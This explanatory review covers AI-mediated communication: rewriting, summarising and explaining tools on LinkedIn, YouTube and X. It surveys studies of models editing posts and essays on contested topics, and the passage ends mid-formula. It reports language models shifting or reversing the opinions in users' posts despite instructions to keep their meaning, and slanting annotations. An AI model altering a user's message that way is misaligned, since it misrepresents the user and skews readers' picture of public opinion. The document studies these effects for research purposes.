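# AI as a mediator of communication between people and its influence on public opinion

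## What it means for AI to mediate communication between people

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Hasso Plattner Institute and the University of Oxford, opens with an imagined case. A social media user who mildly favours AI in schools drafts a post: "AI might be a useful tool for personalizing the education of students." The user clicks a button labelled "Improve my post", and the platform's AI system returns a livelier version. It begins "Let's embrace the potential of AI to personalize learning" and promises a revolution in education for every student. The user finds this version more engaging than the draft and publishes it.

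The user is in favour both before and after the click, but "might be useful" has become a call to action, and readers will take the enthusiasm for the user's own. If the same system shifts millions of posts in the same direction, readers get a skewed picture of what other people think.

AI-mediated communication is communication between people in which an AI system writes, alters, summarises or annotates the messages. The term comes from communication research. Mor Naaman of Cornell Tech traces it to about 2017 and a study by Xiao Ma and colleagues of Airbnb hosts' profiles and how far readers trusted them. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) set out the definition that later work cites, which is communication between people in which an AI "operates on behalf of a communicator by modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to achieve some goal of the communicator.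 Earlier research on email and chat had assumed that, however else the medium affected a conversation, people chose their own words and receivers knew this. Hancock and colleagues argued that AI calls both assumptions into question, especially because senders commonly do not disclose the AI's help.

The phrase "on behalf of" fits today's products imperfectly, because a company builds the button, picks the AI system and writes its instructions, while the user only clicks. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2026) describes the field more loosely, as interactions in which AI systems take part in producing or transforming human messages. This description better fits tools that annotate a post without the author having asked.

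Correcting a typo and generating a whole email both count as mediation. Hancock and colleagues proposed five dimensions for telling such cases apart: the medium, the goal, how much the AI changes, how little supervision it has, and whether it serves the sender or the receiver. In the school example, the medium is text, the change is moderate, and the sender decides on the final wording. The goal is ambiguous, because "improve" could mean making the text clearer or making it more likely to attract attention, and the user cannot tell which.

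### Where the AI acts

The oldest tools work on the sender's text. Autocorrect and predictive text came first, then the "smart replies" in Gmail, which offer the recipient of an email three ready-made answers. Hancock and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hohenstein and Jung, who found that smart replies in text messaging were too positive ("sounds great!"), and they suspected that such options prime people's wording even when people ignore them. A rewriting tool goes further, since it can change every sentence, and readers don't see the writer's original version.

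LinkedIn ran the most prominent rewriting tool for more than two years before withdrawing it in the summer of 2026. According to Engadget's *LinkedIn is testing a 'seems like AI slop' reporting tool*, the company replaced the "rewrite with AI" button, which it had once promoted on every post, with a proofreader that LinkedIn's product chief Hari Srinivasan said "does not change your voice". LinkedIn announced the change on 30 July, along with a new option to report posts as "AI slop", meaning low-quality machine-made content.

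A proofreader is still a mediator, though a lighter one. Its effect on opinions needs testing, because Tsirtsis and colleagues found that language models shifted the opinions in posts even when explicitly told to preserve their meaning. After the withdrawal, people can still use AI to rewrite their LinkedIn posts by pasting a draft into an outside chatbot. *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, flagged 40% of long posts and 30% of short posts on the site as fully AI-generated. These figures do not measure how many of the posts began as a person's own draft, or how many went through LinkedIn's button.

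AI summaries change what the receiver reads but leave the original intact. Some people will see the summary first, and others will never open the original. YouTube, for example, offers AI video summaries. YouTube (2024) presented them as a way to check whether a video suits the viewer, and as a supplement to the creator's own description. The company tested them on select English-language videos and then extended them to viewers worldwide, according to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Expands AI-Generated Video Summaries, Adds New Tools*.

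YouTube has since put much of its effort into answers on request. Its Ask YouTube tool lets viewers of select videos ask about what they are watching. On its help page, YouTube explains that language models generate the answers from material on YouTube and the web, and warns that their accuracy may vary. A search version reached the mobile app in the United States in October 2026 (McNeal, 2026, *YouTube's chat-style search lands on mobile*). That month YouTube also began a limited American test that places AI-written previews above ordinary search results on desktop. Siddiqui (2026), in *YouTube's new search feature takes a page from Google Search*, called this bad news for creators because viewers may no longer click through. On 30 November the company extended the video-page tool to select live streams, so that latecomers can ask what they missed (Oberoi, 2026, *Ask YouTube now lets you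 catch up on live streams*).

A less certain report, Goodwin's *YouTube test replaces video titles with AI summaries*, says that some Android users saw AI summaries in place of video titles. Goodwin acknowledged that YouTube had not confirmed a wider rollout and that the missing titles may have been a bug. If the change was deliberate, YouTube removed creators' own words from the place where viewers decide what to watch.

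On X, formerly Twitter, the AI explains posts without changing them. In late November 2024, Greg Yang, a co-founder of the AI company xAI, announced a button that users could press if they were "confused by a post", and xAI's language model Grok would explain the post or supply hints (Kumar, 2024, *Elon Musk’s X Working on A Grok Button for X*). The feature, "Explain this post", soon had an icon on every post, according to Social Media Today. It was still in use in 2026, when Tsirtsis and colleagues audited it and found a pro-life tilt in its explanations of posts about abortion. The statements that such a tool adds to a post are contextual claims. Readers can compare these claims with the original post, which they can't do when an AI rewrites the post itself, but the post's author does not control what the claims contain.

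### What falls outside the definition

A chatbot that argues with a user about gun control isn't mediating communication between people, because the user is talking to a machine and usually knows it. Hancock and colleagues left out assistants such as Siri and Alexa because they represent no other person. A bot that talked to thousands of voters on behalf of a candidate would count, because it would represent a human communicator. In an experiment where a chatbot changes minds, the chatbot has a whole conversation to make its case and answer objections. A rewriting tool only contributes a few words to a message sent in someone else's name, so it may not have as large an effect or work for the same reasons.

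The definition also excludes recommendation algorithms, which decide which posts a person sees and in what order but don't change the wording. Hancock and colleagues excluded them on practical grounds, because a definition covering every ranking system and email filter would be too broad to guide research. The exclusion doesn't imply that either ranking or rewording posts has the stronger influence. A feed that ranks one side's posts low could well matter more than a tool that makes them a little warmer.

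Fabricated content includes deepfakes, which are synthetic recordings of people saying or doing things they never said or did. The person depicted in a deepfake did not send it, whereas the improved post about schools has a sender who holds roughly the view it expresses and chose to publish it. This distinction is less clear than the others because a tool can write a complete message from one line of instructions, and at some point little of the message comes from the sender.

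Actual products combine these categories. Ask YouTube answers a search with generated text and video clips, which YouTube says a ranking system selects for relevance, engagement and quality. The viewer can then ask a follow-up question. Because the reply combines recommendation, summary and chatbot, a study of it would have to specify which of them it was measuring.

Mediation need not be harmful, either. In earlier experiments that Huq and colleagues review, smart replies raised people's trust in their conversation partners, and AI rephrasings of political messages improved the conversation without systematically changing participants' policy positions. However, they also report that people may think less of a message when they believe AI helped write it. People can also decline the help, and in Huq and colleagues' own experiment with 711 participants, many adopted few or none of the AI's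 suggestions.

### Terms and measurements

The tools from LinkedIn, YouTube and X all run on language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. The replies vary between attempts, so the same draft can come back mild one time and gushing the next. A single bad rewrite proves little, so careful studies collect several replies for each text.

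Along with the user's draft, the model normally receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company adds and users usually do not see. It can set the tone and length of replies or specify what they must include. X has published its instructions for "Explain this post", so outsiders could test them line by line. Changing one sentence in a system prompt can affect every reply a feature gives, and users may not notice.

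Stance is the position a text takes on an issue: in favour, against or neutral. Both versions of the school post are in favour, so stance alone doesn't show how the AI changed it. Researchers therefore also place opinions on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). If the draft scores 0.6 and the rewrite 0.8, the AI has moved the expressed opinion by 0.2. Tsirtsis and colleagues use software to assign such scores by comparing each text with others already labelled for or against. The score measures only the opinion expressed in the text, which may sound more certain than its writer is.

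If *x* is the score of an original text and *y* is the score of the AI's version, the shift is *y* − *x*. The directional bias is the average shift over many texts. A positive value means that the AI pushes texts towards "in favour", and a negative value means "against". The shifts are averaged so that random changes largely cancel out, but some systematic changes cancel out too. For example, if a tool raised the score of every favourable post by 0.1 and lowered the scores of the same number of hostile posts by 0.1, its directional bias would be zero, even though the debate would have become more extreme.

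Framing is harder to measure. It means guiding readers' interpretation by selecting, stressing or omitting information, without stating anything false. For example, a teacher in a video might describe four benefits of classroom AI and two risks. A summary that led with the risks and mentioned one benefit would contain no error, but someone who read only the summary would get a different idea of the teacher's view than someone who watched the video.

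Studies usually report an average effect with an interval around it. For example, a study's best estimate might be that a tool shifts posts by 0.05 on average, one twentieth of the distance between "against" and "in favour", with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.08. True averages anywhere in that interval are reasonably compatible with the data. Because the interval excludes zero, researchers call the shift statistically significant, which doesn't mean it is large. If the interval instead ran from −0.02 to 0.12, the data would be compatible with no shift but would not show that there was none.

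Tsirtsis and colleagues report 95% credible intervals, which contain the true average with 95% probability, given the data and the statistical model. Many other studies report 95% confidence intervals, which come from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For most purposes, a reader can treat the two alike.

Both kinds of interval describe the average, so a single post can move much further or in the opposite direction. Neither accounts for systematic scoring errors. If the scoring software treats liveliness as conviction, it will score every lively rewrite too high, and collecting more posts will only narrow the interval around the wrong number. This error could affect the post about AI in schools, which contains "Let's embrace" and an exclamation mark.

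## What happens when language models improve posts on contested topics

Tsirtsis and colleagues gave nine language models people's sentences and tweets on contested topics and asked for social media posts that kept the user's voice and meaning. The models still shifted the opinions expressed, mostly in the same directions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) summarised an earlier version of this work for the press in July, in *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*. The latest version covers models from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen), and its appendices list how often each model reversed a post's stance.

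### The editing task

The human texts came from two collections that researchers use to build stance-detection software. The UKP corpus contains single sentences from the web about abortion, cloning, the death penalty, gun control, marijuana legalisation, the minimum wage, nuclear energy and school uniforms. The SemEval collection contains tweets about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Abortion appears in both, so the two cover 13 topics in total.

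The models drafted posts from the UKP sentences and improved the SemEval tweets. For both tasks, the system prompt specified posts of two or three sentences that were "clear and concise while keeping the user's voice and meaning". Requests to improve a tweet had three wordings, for an improved, a more polished or a more engaging version. Each model answered each wording five times, so it produced 15 rewrites of each tweet.

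These instructions favour neither side of any debate, but they call for heavy editing. Many tweets are one sentence long, so a model told to return two or three must add something. Asking for a "more engaging" post also encourages stronger language. The experiment therefore resembles LinkedIn's old rewriting button more than the proofreader that replaced it.

Eight of the nine models are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them. The ninth, gpt-5.6-luna, is proprietary. Most models refused fewer than 2% of the requests, though gpt-oss-20b refused almost 9% of those involving tweets. Tsirtsis and colleagues left the refusals out of the analysis.

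### How the software scores a post

The scoring starts with an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of about 4,000 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each topic, Tsirtsis and colleagues averaged the lists of all the human texts in favour, and did the same for all the human texts against. They then measured how closely a new text resembled each average. If *s₊* is its similarity to the "in favour" average and *s₋* its similarity to the "against" average, the score is

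score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s₊* − *s₋*)/*τ*))

A text equally similar to both averages scores 0.5. The constant *τ* determines how quickly the score moves towards 0 or 1 as the two similarities diverge, and the team chose it to fit a sample of 20 texts from each side. Five embedding models score every text, and the final score is an average weighted towards the more accurate models.

Tsirtsis and colleagues used a mixed-effects model instead of averaging the shifts in score, *y* − *x*, directly, because 15 rewrites of one tweet resemble one another and are not 15 independent pieces of evidence. The model allows each tweet and each wording of the request to have its own typical shift, adjusts for whether the original was for or against, and estimates the average shift that remains.

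The main analysis uses only tweets whose stance the software identified correctly, with equal numbers of supportive and hostile tweets, up to 200 of each per topic. It also excludes every rewrite that crossed the midpoint to the other side, because users would be unlikely to publish a post that contradicted their views.

### Results by topic and model

Gemma-3-12b-it, the model the paper examines most closely, produced statistically significant shifts in posts on all six tweet topics. It moved them towards "in favour" on abortion, climate change, feminism, Clinton and Trump, and towards "against" on atheism. The other models and the drafting task produced similar patterns, though a few combinations of model and topic showed no significant shift.

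The appendix gives examples of such shifts. One user joked that trying to improve the world "makes me ugly", with the hashtag #feminist. Llama-3.1-8B changed this to "makes me unapologetically beautiful", and the score rose from 0.70 to 0.97. The rewrite removed the irony, although the user was a feminist in both versions. Another user was "scared" of ending up as a vicar. Gemma-3-27b-it changed this to "half-convinced it's my destiny", and the post's score on the atheism scale fell from 0.23 to 0.06.

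Some rewrites excluded from the main analysis are much worse. When Llama-3.1-8B rewrote a tweet with the hashtag #AbortionIsMurder, its version had the hashtag #ProChoice. Ministral-3-8B turned a sarcastic tweet about cracking ice, tagged #climatechangehoax, into a sincere warning tagged #ClimateAction. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that the software placed on the opposite side from the original, for the closely examined Gemma model and the proprietary GPT model.

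| Topic | gemma-3-12b-it: against → in favour | gemma-3-12b-it: in favour → against | gpt-5.6-luna: against → in favour | gpt-5.6-luna: in favour → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8 | 0.4 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Climate change | 56.7 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 0.6 |
| Gun control | 31.6 | 0.2 | 20.8 | 0.6 |
| Abortion (tweets) | 16.6 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 0.9 |
| Hillary Clinton | 11.7 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Donald Trump | 7.7 | 7.9 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
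| Atheism | 1.3 | 19.3 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Death penalty | 0.3 | 21.8 | 1.6 | 11.2 |

The GPT model reversed far fewer posts, but its reversals ran in the same direction as Gemma's on most topics. On atheism, they ran slightly the other way. Seven of the nine models reversed at least a quarter of the anti-feminist tweets, and all nine reversed more than a tenth of the arguments for the death penalty. A user who reads the result before posting would probably catch a complete reversal, but the smaller shifts that the main analysis measures are easier to miss.

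Tsirtsis and colleagues also tested whether a model's own opinion predicts its edits. They had models complete a statement beginning "I believe that" on each topic and scored the answers with the same software. The correlation between stated opinion and editing bias was .41, which means stated opinion accounts for about a sixth of the variation in bias. This figure comes from only five models and six tweet topics, and the models behaved so much alike that they hardly count as independent cases. Atheism was again an exception. The models spoke of it favourably but edited posts against it, so a company that checked its model only by asking for opinions would have expected the wrong bias on that topic.

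### Whether the scores measure opinion

The software classified 90.1% of the UKP sentences and 86.6% of the tweets correctly. It did worse on feminism (81.6%) and gun control (82.6%), two of the topics with the most lopsided reversals. For abortion, the one topic in both collections, Tsirtsis and colleagues also built the averages from one collection and classified texts from the other, and accuracy stayed at 83 to 84% despite the change of format. But these figures come from human texts and measure only whether the software picked the right side. It remains untested whether a post scoring 0.9 expresses a stronger opinion than one scoring 0.7, or whether the software classifies AI-written text as accurately as tweets.

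The scores may track clarity, but clarity alone can't produce a large directional bias unless one side's posts start out vaguer than the other's, which may well be true of some topics. If a model only made each post clearer, supportive posts would score higher and hostile posts lower. With equal numbers on each side, the two effects would roughly cancel.

A change in tone is harder to rule out as an explanation for the shifts in score. Gemma raised the scores of posts about both Trump and Clinton, who ran against each other in 2016. A habit of making everything sound warmer would explain both increases better than a preference for one party. It could also explain the shift on atheism, because the "against" posts include plainly religious ones. One only lists three of the Ten Commandments. When Ministral-3-8B added emojis and "Stay blessed!" to it, the score fell from 0.24 to 0.07, although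 neither version mentions atheism. The rewrite is more devout, but it doesn't clearly express stronger opposition to atheism.

Two checks in the paper address these doubts. In the first, Tsirtsis and colleagues added one of six statements to the start of Gemma's system prompt, ranging from "You strongly support conservative views" to the liberal equivalent. The measured bias moved as expected. For example, with more conservative statements, the shift in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed. So the scores respond when the opinion in a text changes, but the check doesn't establish that a score of zero means no bias. Software that mistakes a warm tone for support could pass this test and still report a bias where none exists.

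The second check put the reversed posts back into the analysis. The results stayed much the same, so dropping those posts did not create the effect. Reversals occurred disproportionately in the direction of each model's bias, and if anything, leaving them out hides the most serious failures.

Neither check replaces human readers, and the paper acknowledges that involving people would guard against the software's errors. An experiment on a related task shows how much such errors can matter. Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, gave a model one of five positions on a proposition, from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly", and asked for a short argument. In a separate call, the same model read the argument and chose the position it expressed. Across 112 propositions, none of nine models recovered the original position more than 70% of the time. GPT-5.4 almost always recovered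 the two strong positions but recovered a plain "Agree" or "Disagree" only about 14% of the time, usually because it read moderate positions as strong ones. This happened on both sides, so much of the drift would cancel out if shifts toward agreement and disagreement were averaged together.

Liu and colleagues had nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments on one proposition, that people should abandon the use of AI. When the assigned position was "Disagree", most of the readers did not find the arguments any stronger than that, and the exaggeration came from the AI reader. When the assigned position was "Agree", the people confirmed that all 20 arguments argued the opposite. An automated judge can thus exaggerate the intensity of a position and still be right that it has been reversed. This evidence covers only one proposition, and the scoring software of Tsirtsis and colleagues works differently,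 but the direction of the shifts it reports likewise deserves more trust than their size.

The age of the tweets is another limitation. They date from around 2016, when Clinton was a presidential candidate, and the arguments and hashtags from then may not represent what people post now. The models also struggled with sarcasm, so a less sarcastic set of tweets might produce fewer reversals.

### Edits that should have been minor

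Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, tested lighter editing and compared it with human revision. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and then revised after feedback from an expert. They gave the first drafts and the same feedback to gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from expanding the essay to correcting only its grammar.

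The models changed the essays more than the students had, even when asked for minimal edits. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked only to fix the grammar, changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which no longer followed. Other edits moved essays towards support for self-driving cars.

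Abdulhai and colleagues also compared embeddings and found that the models moved essays in a common direction, while the students' revisions went in many directions. This is weaker evidence of a change in opinion than it looks, because embeddings capture style as well as content. Even the minimal edits cut pronouns by 31 to 56% and added many adjectives. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), three models rewrote 300 personal narratives, and each of the 13 style markers measured moved in the same direction for every model. For example, the rewrites used fewer contractions and less first person. The common direction in the essays could therefore reflect a shared style rather than a shared position on self-driving cars. The edited sentences are better evidence that meaning changed.

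In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use a chatbot. Heavy users produced 68.9% more neutral essays, in relative terms, than people without access. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and those who relied on it most may already have cared less about the question. Tsirtsis and colleagues, by contrast, found that posts became more emphatic. A model that writes an essay from a bare question may well stay neutral, while the same model, asked to liven up a post, can exaggerate the view the post already expresses.

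### When the model writes from scratch

In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) measured what models write when the user supplies a topic but no draft. They combined 3,916 request templates from real chatbot conversations, such as "write a blog about", with neutral, positive and negative versions of 212 political issues, which gave about 2.5 million prompts. They tested ten models on a sample of 1,000 templates and used another language model to sort the answers into five stances, from "only pro" to "only con".

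On neutral prompts, each model's answers expressed the same stance at least half the time on more than 70% of the issues. This consistency is welcome on some issues, such as domestic violence, where few people want a balanced essay. But GPT-4o-mini also wrote consistently in favour of gender-inclusive language and reducing carbon emissions, which both divide Americans. Its answers had a consistent stance on 180 of the 212 issues and favoured one side on 111.

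When users asked for a particular side, the models usually complied. GPT-4o-mini wrote consistently positive texts for 167 of the positively framed issues and negative texts for 197 of the negatively framed ones. However, it often added an unrequested point for the other side, and the models were harder to steer on issues where their default stance was stronger. This fits the finding that stated opinions show up in edits, and it shows that they can appear as caveats as well as extra enthusiasm.

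Röttger and colleagues compared the models with American voters on 20 of the issues. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of them, though the voter data came from self-selected visitors to a political website. Democratic voters were almost evenly split on the death penalty, while the models wrote clearly against it. All nine models in the editing experiments pushed arguments about the death penalty the same way, and warmth alone would not obviously have that effect.

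The ten models tested in *IssueBench* had very similar patterns of answers. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), every pair differed by less than 0.03 on average. Newer models may be less uniform. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, applied the method in Swedish before Sweden's 2026 election, testing six more recent models on 107 policy proposals. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles, but ChatGPT wrote neutral text more often, and Grok diverged on migration, crime and gender. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but the differences in distance between parties were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Which company's model a platform installs therefore matters, at least on some issues.

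### Why models shift stance

A language model could pick up a slant in either of the two main stages of its training. In pre-training, it learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the web. In post-training, developers tune the resulting "base model" with example answers and human judgements of which answers are better.

Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that overlapping internet data may explain why models from different companies behave alike. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the training data of open-source models and found more left-leaning than right-leaning content in every dataset. Stances in the data correlated strongly with the models' behaviour, and in most cases the correlation was already present in the base model. This doesn't prove that the data caused the behaviour,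 but the correlation's presence before post-training is evidence that human raters are not the only cause.

*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about geopolitics. Across seven families of open-weight models, the base models were often much more neutral about countries than the finished models. For six of the seven developers, post-training moved answers in the direction associated with the developer's own country or region. Both findings can be true, because a model's slant on abortion need not have the same source as its slant on China. There is a hint of this in *IssueBench*, where the models differed most on two questions about Chinese politics, and the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek stood apart from the others.

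Post-training could also shift stances without anyone intending a political effect. Röttger and colleagues point out that models may support same-sex marriage because they follow OpenAI's guidelines to "encourage fairness and kindness", rather than because Democrats support it. Similarly, a model trained to be polite will soften an insulting tweet when editing it, and if the insult expressed most of the tweet's opposition to feminism, little opposition will remain. If one side of a debate posts more abuse, softening the language will move the average stance towards the politer side. This would explain some of the lopsided reversals, but nobody has yet tested it by comparing rude and civil posts that express the same opinion.

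Models' tendency to rewrite too much may be the easiest problem to fix. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) found that models scatter edits through a text and often change its meaning, while people tend to make self-contained edits that preserve it. They trained a model with rewards for staying close to the original meaning and for making the argument more appropriate. The model proposes edits sentence by sentence, and the writer can accept or reject each one. After several rounds of editing, the results were almost as appropriate as a full rewrite. They did not measure whether the edits favoured one side of a debate, so such a model could still be biased, but the writer would see each change before publishing it.

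## How AI-assisted writing changes what readers think of the writer

In *Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked readers for their impressions of writers. Software can score a rewritten post from "against" to "in favour", but it can't show what a person would conclude about the writer. Unlike *IssueBench*, which Paul Röttger also led, this study used opinions from real writers and ratings from thousands of human readers. Writers who used AI seemed more extreme, more confident, better educated and less angry than the same people did in their own words. Such a systematic difference is a perception distortion ("persona distortion" in the paper).

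### One opinion, two texts

The main study, the first of five, ran in June and July 2025 with a sample of 1,501 UK adults that matched the census on age, gender and race. Each writer received three political propositions at random from a pool of 100, with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing positions. One proposed compulsory COVID-19 vaccination for everyone eligible. The writer rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points, and then expanded these into a paragraph of at least 100 words.

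A language model then received the number, the bullet points or the full paragraph. From a number or bullet points, it wrote a paragraph of 100 to 150 words. If it received only a number, it had to make up the writer's reasons. If it received a full paragraph, it was told either to "rewrite" or to "improve" the text without changing the length. Every writer encountered all three models in the study (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and ChatGPT-4o) and all three kinds of input.

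Next, the writers edited the AI's paragraph if needed until they felt it reflected their opinion, and chose which text they would rather use to explain that opinion to someone. They edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly lightly, and preferred the AI's version in 63% of the 4,503 cases. In just over half of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. Their own paragraph was already finished, so convenience doesn't explain this preference, though it may explain why they edited so little.

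A separate group of 10,017 readers each rated ten paragraphs without knowing who had written them or that AI might be involved. They answered 29 questions about the writer's political opinion, personality, emotions and demographics, and about the quality of the writing. The main analysis leaves out the 16% of cases in which the writer preferred their own text, because those AI versions would rarely reach a reader in real life. Including them does not change the conclusions.

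### What readers inferred

On scales from 0 to 100, AI assistance made writers seem 4.3 points more extreme in their political opinions and 7.4 points more confident. Readers also rated the text about 23 points more informative, which was the largest effect, and about 9 points clearer. Writers seemed friendlier and more hopeful, and ratings of their anger and disgust each fell by about 3 points. Some changes were tiny, such as a drop of under one point in how open writers seemed to changing their minds.

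The confidence ratings for human-written paragraphs had a standard deviation of 24 points, so the AI moved the average by about a third of a standard deviation. A reader would struggle to notice a difference that small in a single paragraph.

The shift in extremity makes writers seem farther from the midpoint, whichever side they started on, so it differs from the directional bias that Tsirtsis and colleagues measured topic by topic.

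Readers chose education and income from ordered bands, so Röttger and colleagues report these effects as odds ratios. When the text was AI-assisted, the odds that a reader placed the writer in a higher band were about five times as high for education and more than four times as high for income. The odds that readers took the writer for a native English speaker were also about four times as high. Readers were only slightly more likely to think the writer was white. These changes could matter in a political argument, because readers may take a low-paid immigrant's AI-assisted text about immigration or wages for the view of a well-paid native speaker.

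AI assistance also made writers seem more alike. Ratings varied less for AI-assisted texts than for human ones on 22 of the 29 dimensions. For confidence, the standard deviation fell from 24.1 to 20.5, so hesitant writers were harder to tell from confident ones.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar loss using software in place of readers. The researchers trained classifiers to guess writers' traits from their writing, then tested them on versions polished by GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini. The classifiers' score for party affiliation fell from 0.66 to 0.59, on a measure where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0.49. Their score for age group fell almost to the level of guessing.

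When texts had been polished, the classifiers more often labelled their authors as Democrats, including Republican authors, and also leaned towards "older" and "male". They had been trained only on unpolished text, so some of these errors may be due to unfamiliar prose. The two studies also differ on warmth, as the classifiers detected less empathy in the polished texts, whereas the British readers found AI-assisted writers friendlier.

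Röttger and colleagues found that, on the whole, AI help made readers' impressions of writers less accurate. They compared readers' ratings with the writers' own answers to the same questions, such as how confident they were. AI could also make an impression more accurate in some cases, because someone with a firm opinion may express it so clumsily that readers think they are unsure, and fixing the prose would correct that.

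### Input, model and country

The model distorted readers' impressions of the writer less when it received more of the writer's own text. The average size of the distortion across 20 dimensions, each rated from 0 to 100, was 10.2 points when the model had only the number and 9.8 when it had the bullet points. When the model had the full paragraph, the average was 5.9 points if it was asked to "improve" the text and 4.5 if it was asked to "rewrite" it.

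Giving the model bullet points barely helped, even though they supplied the reasons it would otherwise have invented. This suggests that the distortion comes mostly from the AI's way of writing rather than from made-up arguments. The gap between "improve" and "rewrite" matters for product design because the button in the example of the post about AI in schools uses the word "improve".

The choice of model made little difference. The average distortion was 8.4 points for both Claude and ChatGPT and 8.3 for DeepSeek, and no two models significantly distorted the same dimension in opposite directions. All three were current in mid-2025, and newer models may write differently. The results also come only from Britain, where readers may infer class and education from prose in ways that readers elsewhere do not, so the demographic findings are probably the least likely to hold abroad.

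### Whether readers suspect AI

Nothing prompted the readers in this study to suspect AI, and readers who did suspect it might discount a polished post. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, found that even a tool as simple as smart replies changed how conversation partners saw one another, in both friendly and unfriendly directions.

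*Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) tested whether people suspect AI use when they are told nothing about how a message was written. The study showed 647 Americans an email in one of four imagined situations, at work or in private life. People who knew that AI had generated the message judged the sender much more harshly than people who knew the sender had written it. Those who received no information about its origin judged the sender as favourably as those who knew it was human-written, even though 46% of participants had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. In a later article for The Conversation, Molnar reported that across two such experiments, with more than 1,300 people in total, frequent AI users were no more suspicious by default than anyone else.

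Röttger and colleagues did not tell readers whether AI had helped with the writing, which matches ordinary reading fairly well. The match may be weaker for political posts on a site like LinkedIn, where people can now report "AI slop" and may be looking for it.

### Why writers accept changes they object to

Röttger and colleagues also asked the writers to rate how acceptable they would find each kind of distortion, from 0 to 100. On average, the writers rated seeming clearer at 81 and seeming more informative at 73, but seeming more politically extreme at only 35. About 69% objected to AI making them seem more extreme, and 45% to AI making them seem more moderate. Yet the writers left most of the AI paragraphs unchanged.

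The writers may not have known that AI exaggerates, or they may have known and thought the clearer prose was worth it. The second study tested these explanations with 669 new writers. Most of them saw a pop-up warning before editing and again before choosing between the texts. Depending on the group, the warning said that AI tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, that it tends to make writers seem more extreme and less open to changing their views, or both. A control group saw no warning.

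None of the three warnings significantly changed how often writers edited the AI paragraphs or preferred the AI's text. In the control group, writers edited 23.1% of the paragraphs and preferred the AI's text 57.8% of the time. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation, though with only 154 to 185 writers per warning, the study could have missed a small effect. The warnings also described a general tendency, and a writer can believe that AI tends to exaggerate without noticing that the paragraph on the screen exaggerates their own view.

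There is evidence that writers fail to notice when AI-assisted text sounds less like them. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people edit AI drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows and apologies, with at least two minutes for each. The editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, as measured by software that recognises authors, but the edited texts remained closer to AI text than to what the same people wrote unaided. The participants considered the edited texts just as representative of their style as their unaided writing.

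In the essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, on the other hand, people who relied heavily on the chatbot did notice a difference. They said that their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were as satisfied with the result as people who had written without AI. This looks more like a trade-off. Both explanations could be right, since it may be easier for people to notice that a text doesn't sound like them than to judge how extreme a stranger will find it.

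Participants in all these experiments had little at stake. They didn't have to defend the paragraph to a colleague or see it under their own name, and they might have edited more carefully if they had. Many social media posts also get little care, so the study may be a better guide to those than to something like a letter to an employer.

### Making the AI more faithful

If warnings don't help, developers could change the AI. The third study tested this with 769 writers and 2,543 readers, and tried to reduce extremity because writers disliked it so much. The AI worked only from bullet points, the condition in which it had exaggerated most. Each writer was given three versions of the AI in random order: an unmodified one, one with extra instructions and one that chose among several drafts.

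The unmodified AI made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. The extra instructions described this effect, noted that most writers dislike it, and asked the AI to preserve the writer's stance. With them, the effect was 6.2 points, a reduction too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

The third version, which the paper calls reranking, used two reward models (AI models that predict how people will rate something). Röttger and colleagues trained both on the ratings from the main study. One uses an AI paragraph to predict where readers would place the writer's stance, from 0 to 100. The other uses the writer's bullet points to predict where readers would have placed the writer's own paragraph, since someone who asks an AI for a paragraph normally hasn't written one.

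The AI produced ten candidate paragraphs, and the system compared the predictions for each. If *s* is the predicted stance of a candidate and *t* the predicted stance of the writer's own text, the candidate's excess extremity is

δ = |*s* − 50| − |*t* − 50|

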